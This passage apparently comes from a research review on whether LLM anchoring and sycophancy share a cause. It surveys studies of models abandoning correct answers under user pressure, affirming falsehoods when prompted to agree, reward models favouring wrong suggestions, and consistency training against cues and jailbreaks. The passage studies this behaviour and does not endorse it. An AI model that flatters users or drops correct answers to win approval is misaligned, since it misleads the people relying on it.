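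Multiple choice also affects anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues varied the number of options, the instruction-tuned Qwen moved toward both anchors on 2 percent of questions with two options, but on 66 percent with nine. With two options, its average answer moved away from the anchors. A pathway that researchers find in this format may therefore differ from the one a model uses when it writes its own estimate.

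A more informative experiment would ask the model for open-ended estimates and present the same number as either a random result, a user's guess or a figure from a reliable source. If patching the cue heads removed a similar amount of the shift toward the number in all three cases, the heads would probably be copying the number. If patching removed little of the shift caused by the random result but much more of the shift caused by the reliable figure, that would suggest a shared inference about how far to trust a speaker.

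## Where in training the deference is learned

A language model could learn to defer to speakers either in pretraining, by predicting text, or in post-training, from a reward for approval. If someone in a transcript says "I think the answer is B", the answer that follows is more likely to be B, so a model predicts the text better if it raises the probability of B. Learning from text could therefore produce both anchoring and factual sycophancy. A reward for approval could produce sycophancy, but it is less clear why it would make a model shift its estimate toward a number from a slot machine.

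Preference optimization is the only stage of post-training that directly rewards approval. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before it, trains the model to imitate examples. Some models have a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, such as the answer to a math problem. A few developers release the model from after each stage, so researchers can see when an effect appears.

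### Anchoring and the pretrained model

Language models show anchoring before any training that rewards them for winning approval. In the multiple-choice test by Owusu and colleagues, a high number from a slot machine moved the average answer of the base Qwen2.5-7B by 13 percent of the range of options, compared with 20 percent after instruction tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 4 percent before tuning and 2 percent after. Pretraining could teach a model to make inferences about speakers, but it could also teach the model to copy, because people often repeat words and numbers they have just used.

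Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases depend more on pretraining or on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in the fine-tuned models. If pretraining matters more, models that share a pretrained version should have more similar biases than models that share a fine-tuning dataset, and the reverse should hold if fine-tuning data matters more.

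The models grouped better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data. The researchers scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01, so even the best grouping was loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

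Anchoring was one of the 32 biases. A typical prompt asked a manager "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before asking for an allocation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average anchoring score was 0.04 and 0.08 for the two versions of OLMo, and 0.15 and 0.18 for the two versions of T5. Changing the fine-tuning data made less difference than changing the pretrained model. But three runs of T5 on the same fine-tuning data scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so the anchoring scores alone are weak evidence for this pattern. The bandwagon effect, perhaps the closest of the 32 biases to sycophancy, did not show it.

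OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment cannot trace a bias to particular pretraining text. Fine-tuning may still matter. Itzhak and colleagues report scores from before fine-tuning for three biases, and all were close to zero. They think that pretraining creates a latent tendency, which fine-tuning brings out.

### Why base models can look immune to users

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues concluded from their study of directions in activations that alignment tuning largely creates models' susceptibility to cues. Four of their five base models flipped their answers on only 0.2 to 4 percent as many questions as their tuned versions. Llama-3.1-8B flipped 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception and flipped more often before tuning.

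The base models received exactly the same prompts as the tuned ones. Tuned models read prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, but base models often cannot use this format. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, by largely the same researchers, found that four of six base models barely answered any questions correctly in chat format. A model can flip only on questions it first answered correctly, so low accuracy limits its number of flips. Suppose a base model answers 10 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives up 9 of those answers, while a tuned model answers 700 correctly and gives up 350. The base model has 2.6 percent as many flips as the tuned model, even though it gave up 90 percent of its correct answers and the tuned model gave up 50 percent.

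Base models do follow cues when the questions are in plain text, which both base and tuned versions can read. Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions on questions that both answered correctly, and found that tuning significantly lowered the flip rate in four of six models. It raised the rate in OLMo-2 from 33 to 43 percent, though that increase was not significant when they scored the model's written answers. The July comparison is therefore poor evidence that base models resist users. The question format may also explain its finding that base models' activations carry little trace of the cue.

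Even if a model can handle the prompt format both before and after tuning, a lower flip rate afterwards may only mean that tuning made it more confident in its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how strongly a model favors its answer separately from how far a suggestion shifts its log-odds.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to final releases. Every base model ranked sources in the same order as the models tuned from it, and a professor influenced it more than an unreliable source did. Simple copying would not produce that ranking, and preference optimization could not have produced it, because base models have not been through that stage. This is the best evidence that models learn from text to weigh a speaker's reliability.

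By contrast, the tendency to give in during a conversation seems to be added in post-training and to have little to do with evidence. When the user objected "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every tuned model dropped its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, which a Bayesian listener would not do. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave in quickly to challenges in the pricing experiment.

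### What assistant tuning and reinforcement learning change

Post-training can make a model follow cues even when it doesn't reward agreement. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the model chose the cued wrong answer at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. Some of this may reflect weaker knowledge, because the lightly tuned models answered only 48 to 54 percent of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on 939,000 examples.

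The researchers got part of the effect without training. They took questions on which a tuned model gives in and placed eight turns of generic dialogue before each one. The base model then chose the cued answer 69 percent of the time, up from 22 percent. The same eight texts did not strengthen the cue's effect when the researchers wrote them as questions and answers without chat roles. The base model already tended to follow suggestions in plain text, and assistant tuning apparently extends that tendency to chat by teaching the model to operate in chat format.

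Gupta and colleagues found that the final reinforcement learning stage made Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 more susceptible to cues. They compared versions of the models from before and after this stage, measuring how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The models did not become reliably less confident, so growing uncertainty doesn't explain the result.

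To see what had changed, the researchers ran each version of the two smaller models with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level, so reinforcement learning had changed the models' attention patterns. A reward for approval cannot be the direct cause, because this stage used verifiable rewards. The increase is also not inevitable. Meta's own tuned model, built on the same base as the smaller Tulu-3, was less susceptible than that model, and the largest Tulu-3 model's susceptibility did not change, although its update was also very small.

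In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy in three open models at every stage of training. The table gives their results in percent for two benchmarks. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal. The other measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

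| Benchmark and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

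Factual and social sycophancy move in opposite directions between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, which is another reason to treat them separately. Preference optimization changes little by comparison. Across these benchmarks and a third on political and philosophical opinions, it raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The high rates for base models under rebuttal do not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, because these rebuttals went on to claim authority, give reasons and cite sources, whereas a bare objection offers no reasons or evidence.

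Approval may still have influenced these models indirectly. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from other language models that had been through preference optimization. A model could learn to agree with users by imitating those models, before any rater sees its replies.

Some base models have already been trained on assistant data. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 models, from early pretraining to release. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict written as if the assistant had already given it. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark. Most models began yielding before post-training, but at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 24 points at the end of the first phase of pretraining.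 This rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers began mixing in instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded in the earliest version tested, while Apertus v1 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning.

An effect in a base model therefore did not necessarily come from ordinary human text. OLMo-3 would be a good model for testing whether anchoring and sycophancy have a common origin, because researchers could check whether anchoring also jumps when the instruction data is added.

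Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model yields on. They predicted how strongly six released models, all of which had been through supervised fine-tuning, would yield to pressure on each moral question. After accounting for the models' answers without pressure, using the base model as a predictor removed at most 15 percent of the remaining error. Using the same released model after preference optimization removed 85 to 98 percent, and using another model tuned from the same base removed at most 44 percent. The models don't shift their log-odds by the same amount on every question, as a Bayesian listener who trusted the user equally on all of them would. Post-training may have changed how much credibility they assign to users on particular subjects, or taught them habits specific to those subjects.

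### How a reward for approval amplifies agreement

The case that training on human approval causes deference began with the data developers use for preference optimization. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) labeled pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, including whether a reply matches the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted 71.3 percent of people's choices in new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter language model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

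Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference changes a model's behavior. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which replies raters prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case,

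probability of a reply after training ∝ probability before × exp(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, agreeing earns 1 more point of reward than correcting the user, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, a probability of 40 percent. If the model had agreed only once in a thousand times, it would still agree less than three times in a thousand. Training amplifies agreement where the model already sometimes agrees.

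Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among the replies the model would have given before training. When optimization is weak, this requires agreeing replies to get higher reward on average than corrections. If the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, whether they do depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get lower reward on average. If raters choose it 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09 and the reward favors correction.

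Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's answer. Agreement got the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers also had a model generate several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Preference optimization can therefore increase sycophancy on some prompts while reducing it on others, which may be why its overall effect in the three open models was small and inconsistent.

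Reward models can favor a user's wrong answer even on questions they otherwise get right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions where each scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting a direction from the models' activations, but this also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

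A reward model is built on a pretrained language model, so this bias could come from pretraining rather than from raters. The reward model may treat the user's answer as evidence, as base models do. If so, the reward for approval would partly come from an inference learned in pretraining, and would reinforce that same inference.

Raters' preference for agreement looks weaker than the early work suggested. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of cases and less validating in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. It was often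 largest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. But on invalid moral claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so what a model learns depends on whose choices its developers train it on.

Developers also use language models as judges during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. They chose the values most likely to favor agreement, but emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 percentage points.

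### What approval could explain about an irrelevant number

A user who mentions that a slot machine stopped on 160 has expressed no opinion about lions, so the model gains no approval by raising its estimate. A reward for agreement could still affect anchoring indirectly if it taught the model to give more weight to everything in the user's message. Anchoring should then grow during post-training, but the evidence is mixed. Owusu and colleagues found that tuning strengthened the pull of both high and low numbers in Qwen, while in Llama it strengthened the pull of low numbers and weakened that of high ones.

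Raters could also pass their own anchoring on to the model. A rater who has just read "160" and knows little about lions may find an estimate of 130 days more plausible than 110, and a reward model trained on such choices would favor anchored answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest something similar for false beliefs, where a rater who shares the user's misconception prefers the reply that repeats it. Researchers could test reward models for anchoring by having them score the answers 110 and 130 with and without the slot machine's number in the prompt. If the number raised the score of 130 relative to 110, optimization could strengthen anchoring even if nobody had rewarded the model for agreeing with a user, because the amplification result applies to any behavior that correlates with reward.

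## Training a model to ignore a suggested answer, and what else changes

If the same inference produced both anchoring and factual sycophancy, training that weakens one should also weaken the other. Researchers have often trained models to ignore a user's suggested answer, but no published study appears to have tested such a model on numerical anchors. The closest evidence comes from how these models respond to other cues, a few of which resemble anchors.

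The usual method is consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer with a cue as without it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that later work builds on, known as BCT. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question and save its reply, whether or not it is right.
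2. Add a suggestion that names a random option, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved reply when the suggestion is present.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, because the model's own replies serve as the targets. Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random so that the model would learn to disregard suggestions rather than reject them. A Bayesian listener would learn from this training to give suggestions no weight, including correct ones, because randomly chosen suggestions provide no information about the right answer.

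### The first test of transfer

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, to ignore suggested answers. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when a cue pointed to it than when no cue did. When the cue was a suggested answer, the difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on new kinds of questions. As a control, they instead trained GPT-3.5 on its own replies to questions without suggestions, and the difference fell to 16 points, so part of the drop came from further training alone.

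They also tested eight biases that were absent from the training. Their average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 in the control. This transfer was much weaker when the training suggestions all used the same wording.

Two of the eight resemble anchors. One is an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, such as "The first character of option B is L", with a note that the fact may be irrelevant. Its effect fell from 14 to 6 points, compared with 12 in the control. The other is a planted earlier answer, which the researchers ask the model to explain as its own. Its effect fell from 33 to 25 points, compared with 32 in the control.

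The training reduced the effect of a fallacious argument for a wrong option only from 67 to 59 points. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy flawed steps, while most of the other cues fix its attention on a particular answer. If they are right, the training weakens the pull of an answer mentioned in the prompt, and that pull is closer to anchoring than to trust in a user.

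### Four methods on the same data

Later methods apply the same idea to other parts of the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the network's activations on the question to match those it would have without the suggestion. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attention consistency training (AttCT), which does the same for the pattern of attention between words.

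Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times with the suggestion and many times without it. Each answer to the version with the suggestion then earns

reward = −(p − q) × (y − p),

where p is the share of answers that match the suggestion when it is present, q is the share that match it when it is absent, and y is 1 if this answer matches and 0 if it does not. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, a matching answer earns −0.15 and any other answer earns 0.35, so the model learns to match the suggestion less often. The reward is zero once the two rates are equal.

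Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared all four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,213 training questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right for 239 of them. The table shows flip rates on new questions, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training | Suggested answer | Average of five other cues | Irrelevant fact | Planted earlier answer |
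|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0 | 54.6 | 25.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 8.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 6.6 | 67.9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 1.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama, original | 55.5 | 42.1 | 13.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 5.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 2.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 2.8 | 63.8 |
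| Llama, RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 0.5 | 25.6 |

Every method made the models follow suggested answers less, but the effect on the other cues was weaker on average and varied widely. In seven of the eight comparisons, the irrelevant fact lost a larger share of its influence than the suggested answer did. The planted answer lost much less, except under RMCT on both models and BCT on Gemma. BCT also made both models follow a fallacious argument more often, raising the flip rate from 74 to 82 percent in Gemma and from 51 to 74 percent in Llama.

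The drop in the irrelevant fact's influence is the best available sign that training a model against users' suggestions could also weaken anchoring. Nobody in the prompt endorses the option the fact mentions, so a model that had learned only to discount users' opinions should respond to the fact as before. But the fact had little influence before training, especially on Llama. It also points to an option's letter, as the training suggestions do, whereas an anchor in an open-ended question is a number that the model has to combine with its own estimate.

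RMCT's results on Gemma need a further correction because the trained model answered D to 54 percent of questions without a cue. A model that tends to answer D will seem to resist cues that name other letters. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this preference, RMCT's advantage over BCT on the five other cues nearly disappeared in Gemma but remained in Llama.

### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

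A model that ignored every cue would do well on all of these tests, because every cue in them names a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. BCT reduced the rate at which Gemma followed right suggestions from 62 to 6 percent, and wrong ones from 57 to 5 percent. RMCT reduced Llama's rate from 58 to 5 percent for right suggestions and from 56 to 5 percent for wrong ones. Across the methods and models, the drop for right suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 larger than the drop for wrong ones.

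A lower general weight on suggestions would produce equal losses. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a right suggestion from a wrong one when both consist of "I believe the answer is" and a letter. It can only decide how much to trust such statements in general, and the training gave it good reason to trust them very little. The equal losses are therefore compatible with the one-inference account, but a model that had learned to ignore the sentence without judging its source would also produce them.

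Gupta and colleagues also tried to teach Bayesian updating directly. They generated BCT's target answers by applying Bayes' rule to the model's plain answer, as if the suggestion were right with probability r. With four options and an r of 0.8, this multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 12. If the model had given that option a probability of 10 percent, it would become the target 57 percent of the time.

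The resulting models were no more selective. On Gemma, with cues at several places in the prompt, the drop in following right suggestions was 1.26 times the drop in following wrong ones after ordinary BCT, and 1.45 times after the Bayesian version. This isn't surprising, since the rule applies the same factor to both. Another version used the correct answers to choose the targets, so the model saw examples of accepting right suggestions and resisting wrong ones, but the ratio was still 1.06. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with cues that are right half the time, may preserve more of the benefit of right suggestions, as *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) reports for one small model.

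### Reference notes and instructions

Some training against sycophancy also makes models respond less to good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used preference optimization to teach four small models to keep a correct answer when the user objected. They then measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one.

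On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama-3.1-8B give up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers 54 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 42 points and raised corrections by 10. The training therefore often reduces corrections, but not always. In three of the four models, it reduced yielding on all four datasets. On three of those datasets, it also reduced corrections prompted either by a reference note or by the same note presented as the user's own view. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the training failed and yielding increased.

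The reference note also lost influence after training, and since it is not a user's opinion, this suggests that the training affected more than deference to users. But these models had also practiced keeping their first answer in a second turn, which is where both the objection and the note appeared. They may have learned to repeat their first answer there without changing how they judge sources. Shapira and colleagues found a similar side effect when they tested system prompts against agreeableness.

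Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found a broader side effect, which they call "context blindness". They studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that knew the right answer but affirmed a falsehood under pressure, for example when the system prompt told them to agree with the user. Training the models on their own replies to the plain question, as BCT does, removed almost all of this behavior. But the models also became worse at following harmless system prompts and keeping secrets, and they stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning. According to Gupta and colleagues, these models also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

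Tang and Khanna largely avoided the problem with two changes. They began each target's reasoning with a sentence acknowledging the pressure and resolving not to yield to it, and they mixed in examples of following ordinary instructions. Neither change was enough alone, but together they cut the false affirmations from more than half of the test cases to under 3 percent, and the models still followed harmless instructions about as well as before. A model can therefore learn to resist a cue without ignoring everything around it, though they tested this with instructions and secrets, not with how a model weighs a number or a textbook.

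### The place of the suggestion in the prompt

If training made a model rely less on what users say, the model would discount a suggestion wherever it appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed suggestions at four points in the prompt and calculated the percentage by which each method reduced how often the model followed wrong ones. A negative percentage means the model followed them more often after training.

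| Model and training | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
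| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

In training, the suggestion always came before the question, and most of the improvement disappeared when it came after the options instead. Llama with RMCT was the main exception. Gemma with RMCT looks like another before accounting for its preference for D. A stricter count that allows for this preference lowers its figures for suggestions placed after the options to 18 and 10 percent.

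Among suggestions that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82 percent of the effect when the suggestion came before the options and 17 percent when it came after them. So the difference is not explained by the fact that suggestions near the end of a prompt are usually more influential even before training. New wordings of the suggestion lost about as much influence as familiar ones, so the models had not just memorized sentences.

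Part of the explanation is that a language model processes text from left to right, so a suggestion can change how it represents the question only if the suggestion comes first. ACT and AttCT train the model to keep its processing of the question unchanged, which does nothing about a suggestion that comes after the question. BCT trains the reply itself, so it doesn't have this limitation, but its effect also fades.

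This dependence on position is the strongest evidence that most of these models learned to respond to one format instead of learning to treat users as less reliable. It also helps explain why other studies report better results. Gautam and colleagues found that AttCT removed about 98 percent of the effect of suggested answers, averaged over five models, but they tested suggestions only in the positions used in training.

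The narrowness comes partly from the training recipe. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training suggestions over all four positions, BCT also worked at the end of the prompt, although on Llama it then worked only half as well at the start. In another variant, tested only on Gemma, they trained the model only on its replies, left out the general instruction data that BCT normally includes, and used a learning rate ten times higher. This removed 85 percent of the effect at the end, even though every training suggestion came at the start, and it reduced the average flip rate for the five other cues from 55 to 19 percent. A stronger form of BCT can therefore bring a model close to giving all cues little weight, but it did not make the model selective, since right suggestions still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones.

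### What the training leaves in the network

Gupta and colleagues traced the errors that remained after training through the attention heads they had earlier linked to several cues, seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the plain prompt corrected 84 to 91 percent of the errors in Gemma and 60 to 81 percent in Llama, depending on the training method. Doing the same with random heads corrected at most 12 percent. Before training, replacing the linked heads' outputs had corrected a similar share of errors, 82 percent in Gemma and 65 percent in Llama, so consistency training did not remove the route by which cues reach the answer.

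To locate the change, the researchers copied the trained attention weights into the original model one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the shared heads reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8 percent. The training seems to reduce what reaches the shared heads. In Gemma, some of these heads' attention to the suggestion fell by about a fifth on questions where ACT or AttCT had succeeded, but hardly changed where the suggestion still worked.

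If anchors influence the answer through the same attention heads as suggested answers do, training a model to ignore suggestions could weaken anchoring only if it also reduced the signal that anchor numbers send to those heads. A cue that reaches the heads by another path could still have its full effect, so training that reduces sycophancy may not reduce anchoring, even if both use the same heads.

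### Better training against one suggestion

BCT trains on replies that researchers collect once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the question with the suggestion throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, scores each piece of the answer. Training then reduces the difference

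log(probability from the model, with the suggestion) − log(probability from the frozen copy, without it).

If the model gives the suggested letter a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the difference in natural log probability is about 1.8, and training makes that letter less likely.

On-policy training reduced the share of questions on which three models chose the suggested wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent on average, while ordinary BCT reduced it to 11.2 percent. The models would have made many of the remaining mistakes anyway, since the suggestion now added only 1 to 3 percentage points. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. But Han and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions in the format used for training, so their results do not show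 whether the improved model would still accept a correct suggestion, or how it would respond to other cues.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training a model on one problem also changes how it handles very different ones. They trained Gemma-3-27B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safeguards. The effect of a user's wrong suggestion fell to 42 percent of its original size, although the training contained no suggested answers. In another test, they trained the network's MLP activations to stay the same whether or not a user suggested an answer. This reduced the effect of suggestions to 4 percent of its original size and made the model less likely to continue a harmful reply that an attacker had started for it. But the model also showed more signs of frustration after users repeatedly rejected its work, and its average score rose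 from 4.5 to 5.9 on a 10-point scale.

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, but the same inference about a speaker's reliability probably does not explain this, because a jailbreak makes no factual claim for the model to weigh. The model may have learned to keep to its usual behavior despite misleading additions to a prompt. If training a model against sycophancy also made it harder to anchor, such learning could also explain that result, without sycophancy and anchoring having a common cause.

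### When the training makes agreement worse

Consistency training can also entrench sycophancy that a model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, is always right, and has the answer confirmed by the model. In the test, the user was wrong. In a typical prompt, the user proposed 8 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6.

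ACT increased the rate at which these models confirmed wrong answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and agreement rose in 18 of 20 training runs. BCT's 10-point increase was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised the rate by about 20 points in base models but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones, so the danger may be small for an ordinary assistant.

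Africa and Mani explain that a sycophantic model's replies to plain prompts are often sycophantic too, and the training copies this. Their explanation is not entirely clear, because the plain prompt in their example contains no proposed answer for the model to confirm. It is easier to understand why the model trusted users before consistency training. A model that has seen only users with correct numbers has reason to consider users reliable, and a Bayesian listener would make the same mistake when they started giving wrong ones. If consistency training taught the model to give users' claims less weight, it should have lowered that trust, but in these models it raised it.

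### The missing test with numbers

The experiment with common divisors is the closest that consistency training has come to testing a numerical anchor, but it measures whether the model confirms the user's number, not how far an estimate moves toward it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports anchoring results for a different kind of training. A model trained on one set of questions about cognitive biases improved from 37.7 to 44.3 percent accuracy on 100 anchoring questions from another set. The training data already included anchoring, so this is transfer between two anchoring tests, not from sycophancy to anchoring.

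A direct test could run the experiment proposed for the cue heads before and after consistency training, giving a model the same number from a random device, a user or a reliable source and comparing its estimates. If the training had lowered the weight the model gives to everything in the prompt, the number would lose influence whatever its source. If it had lowered only the weight given to what users say, the number would lose influence only when it came from a user. If the model had learned only to disregard suggested letters, the number might have as much influence as before from all three sources.

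The comparison should also include a model trained on its own answers without suggestions. On Gemma, that control reduced flips caused by suggested answers about two-thirds as much as BCT did, so a drop in anchoring after BCT might not come from learning to resist the user.

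## Training a model to weigh evidence, and remedies aimed at anchoring

Consistency training mostly teaches models to disregard suggestions. If the problem is that models give the wrong weight to what users say, a better remedy would teach them to weigh it correctly, and the improvement should carry over from opinions to numbers.

### Training toward Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. The simpler one, calibration, adjusts a model's stated probabilities without retraining it, in three steps:

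1. Compare the model's priors with what actually happened, and fit a curve that corrects them.
2. Multiply the odds of each posterior (the probability after the evidence) by the corrected prior odds divided by the original prior odds.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate what the posterior should be, starting from the corrected prior.

Suppose a model's prior is that a deal has an 80 percent chance of going through, but only 60 percent of such deals do. Correcting the prior lowers its odds from 4 to 1.5, which is the same as multiplying them by 0.375. If a friendly remark had raised the model's estimate to 90 percent, or odds of 9, multiplying by the same factor gives odds of about 3.4 and an estimate of 77 percent.

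Correcting only the priors increased the models' Bayesian error, while correcting the posteriors as well reduced it. But this method can't reduce sycophancy. If the user's opinion raised the estimate from 90 to 95 percent, it more than doubled the odds, and it still does after the correction, because the odds before and after the opinion shrink by the same factor. The total shift toward the user's opinion therefore barely changed, going from 0.551 to 0.545 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.398 to 0.402 in GPT-4o mini. The gap in log-odds between the model's posterior and the Bayesian one also stays the same, so the lower error mostly reflects where the probabilities now lie on the scale. Calibration corrects the model's starting point but not how much weight it gives to what speakers say, so even if anchoring and sycophancy share an inference, there is no reason to expect calibration to reduce anchoring.

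The other correction is training. Atwell and colleagues built BayesSFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning, on the model's own posteriors from prompts without any opinion, keeping the 200 closest to Bayes' rule in each of three datasets. They then trained the model to give those posteriors when a third party or the user added an opinion. BayesDPO uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other, in this case the posterior closer to Bayes' rule.

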